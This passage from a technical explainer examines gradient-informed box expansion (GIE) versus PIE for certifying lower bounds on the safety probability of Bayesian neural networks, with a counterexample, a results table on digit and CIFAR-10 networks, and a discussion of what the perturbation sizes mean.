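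A large ρ can also do harm, because the derivatives describe only small changes. Suppose the program draws (0.5, −0.5) and uses λ = 1 and ρ = 1. The output and its derivatives are zero there, so GIE gives the box a half-width of 2 in every direction. This box fails at the first check because it contains the vector (2.5, 1.5), whose output is 3.75. The ordinary box, with a half-width of 1, would have passed, since its largest output is 0.75.

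Batten and colleagues state that GIE, like PIE, always gives a bound at least as high as the 2020 algorithm's for the same draws. This example contradicts the claim for GIE. Their proof works for PIE but not for GIE, because the first box GIE checks is larger than the ordinary one. Checking the ordinary box first would repair the claim. A small starting half-width makes the problem less likely.

### How much the expansion gained

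Batten and colleagues allowed each method the same number of box checks per image. For the fixed boxes, they chose the best half-width by trial. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time. The last three columns give the average lower bound on P_safe:

| Network (units per hidden layer) | ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
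| Digits, 256 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Digits, 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 256 and 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 512 and 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 1,024 and 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, 50 and 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 150 and 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
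| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

GIE more than doubled the bound for the three networks with one hidden layer. It added 0 to 13 percentage points for those with two. Most of the gain for digits comes from letting the width vary between images, which PIE already does.

Gradients helped more on CIFAR-10. For one image, the bound was 36.5% without them and 97.8% with ρ = 0.2. The mass rises so steeply with the width that stretching the box slightly on the right sides can turn a poor bound into an almost perfect one. The best ρ was above zero for every network tested, but it differed between networks, so the user still has to tune it.

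The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks. Only the three fully connected layers at the end of the network were Bayesian. ε was also zero, so T contained only the original image and no attack was possible. P_safe was therefore the probability that a sampled network classifies that image correctly. The 2019 sampling method needs no verifier here, because running each sampled network once shows whether it classifies the image correctly. GIE's average bound of 35.6% was about half the network's accuracy of 72%.

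Batten and colleagues also compared the bounds for all the networks with estimates from sampling. They drew 50 networks for each test and used IBP to check whether each one was safe. The estimates were still higher than the bounds for most networks. The true gap may be even larger, because IBP can fail to verify a safe network.

The digit bounds are also lower than those Berrada and colleagues obtained for the averaged prediction in 2021. With one layer of 128 units and ε = 0.025, they certified 77.2% of images, compared with an average P_safe of at least 58.4% here. For the largest network, they certified 42.4%, compared with a lower bound of zero here. The two studies used different numbers of images, but the main difference is probably that Berrada and colleagues clipped the posterior, which left a much narrower range of weights to cover.

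ε matters as much as the percentages. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level in a standard image file, so the certificates for the 2020 networks with two layers cover no image in that format except the original. A change of 0.025 is about six levels, and only the networks with one hidden layer have bounds for changes that large. The largest of these networks has about 407,000 weights and an average bound of 37.3%. Among the networks with wider posteriors, only the one with two layers of 50 units has a bound for changes of more than one level. It has about 42,000 weights and an average bound of 71.8% for changes of up to two levels.
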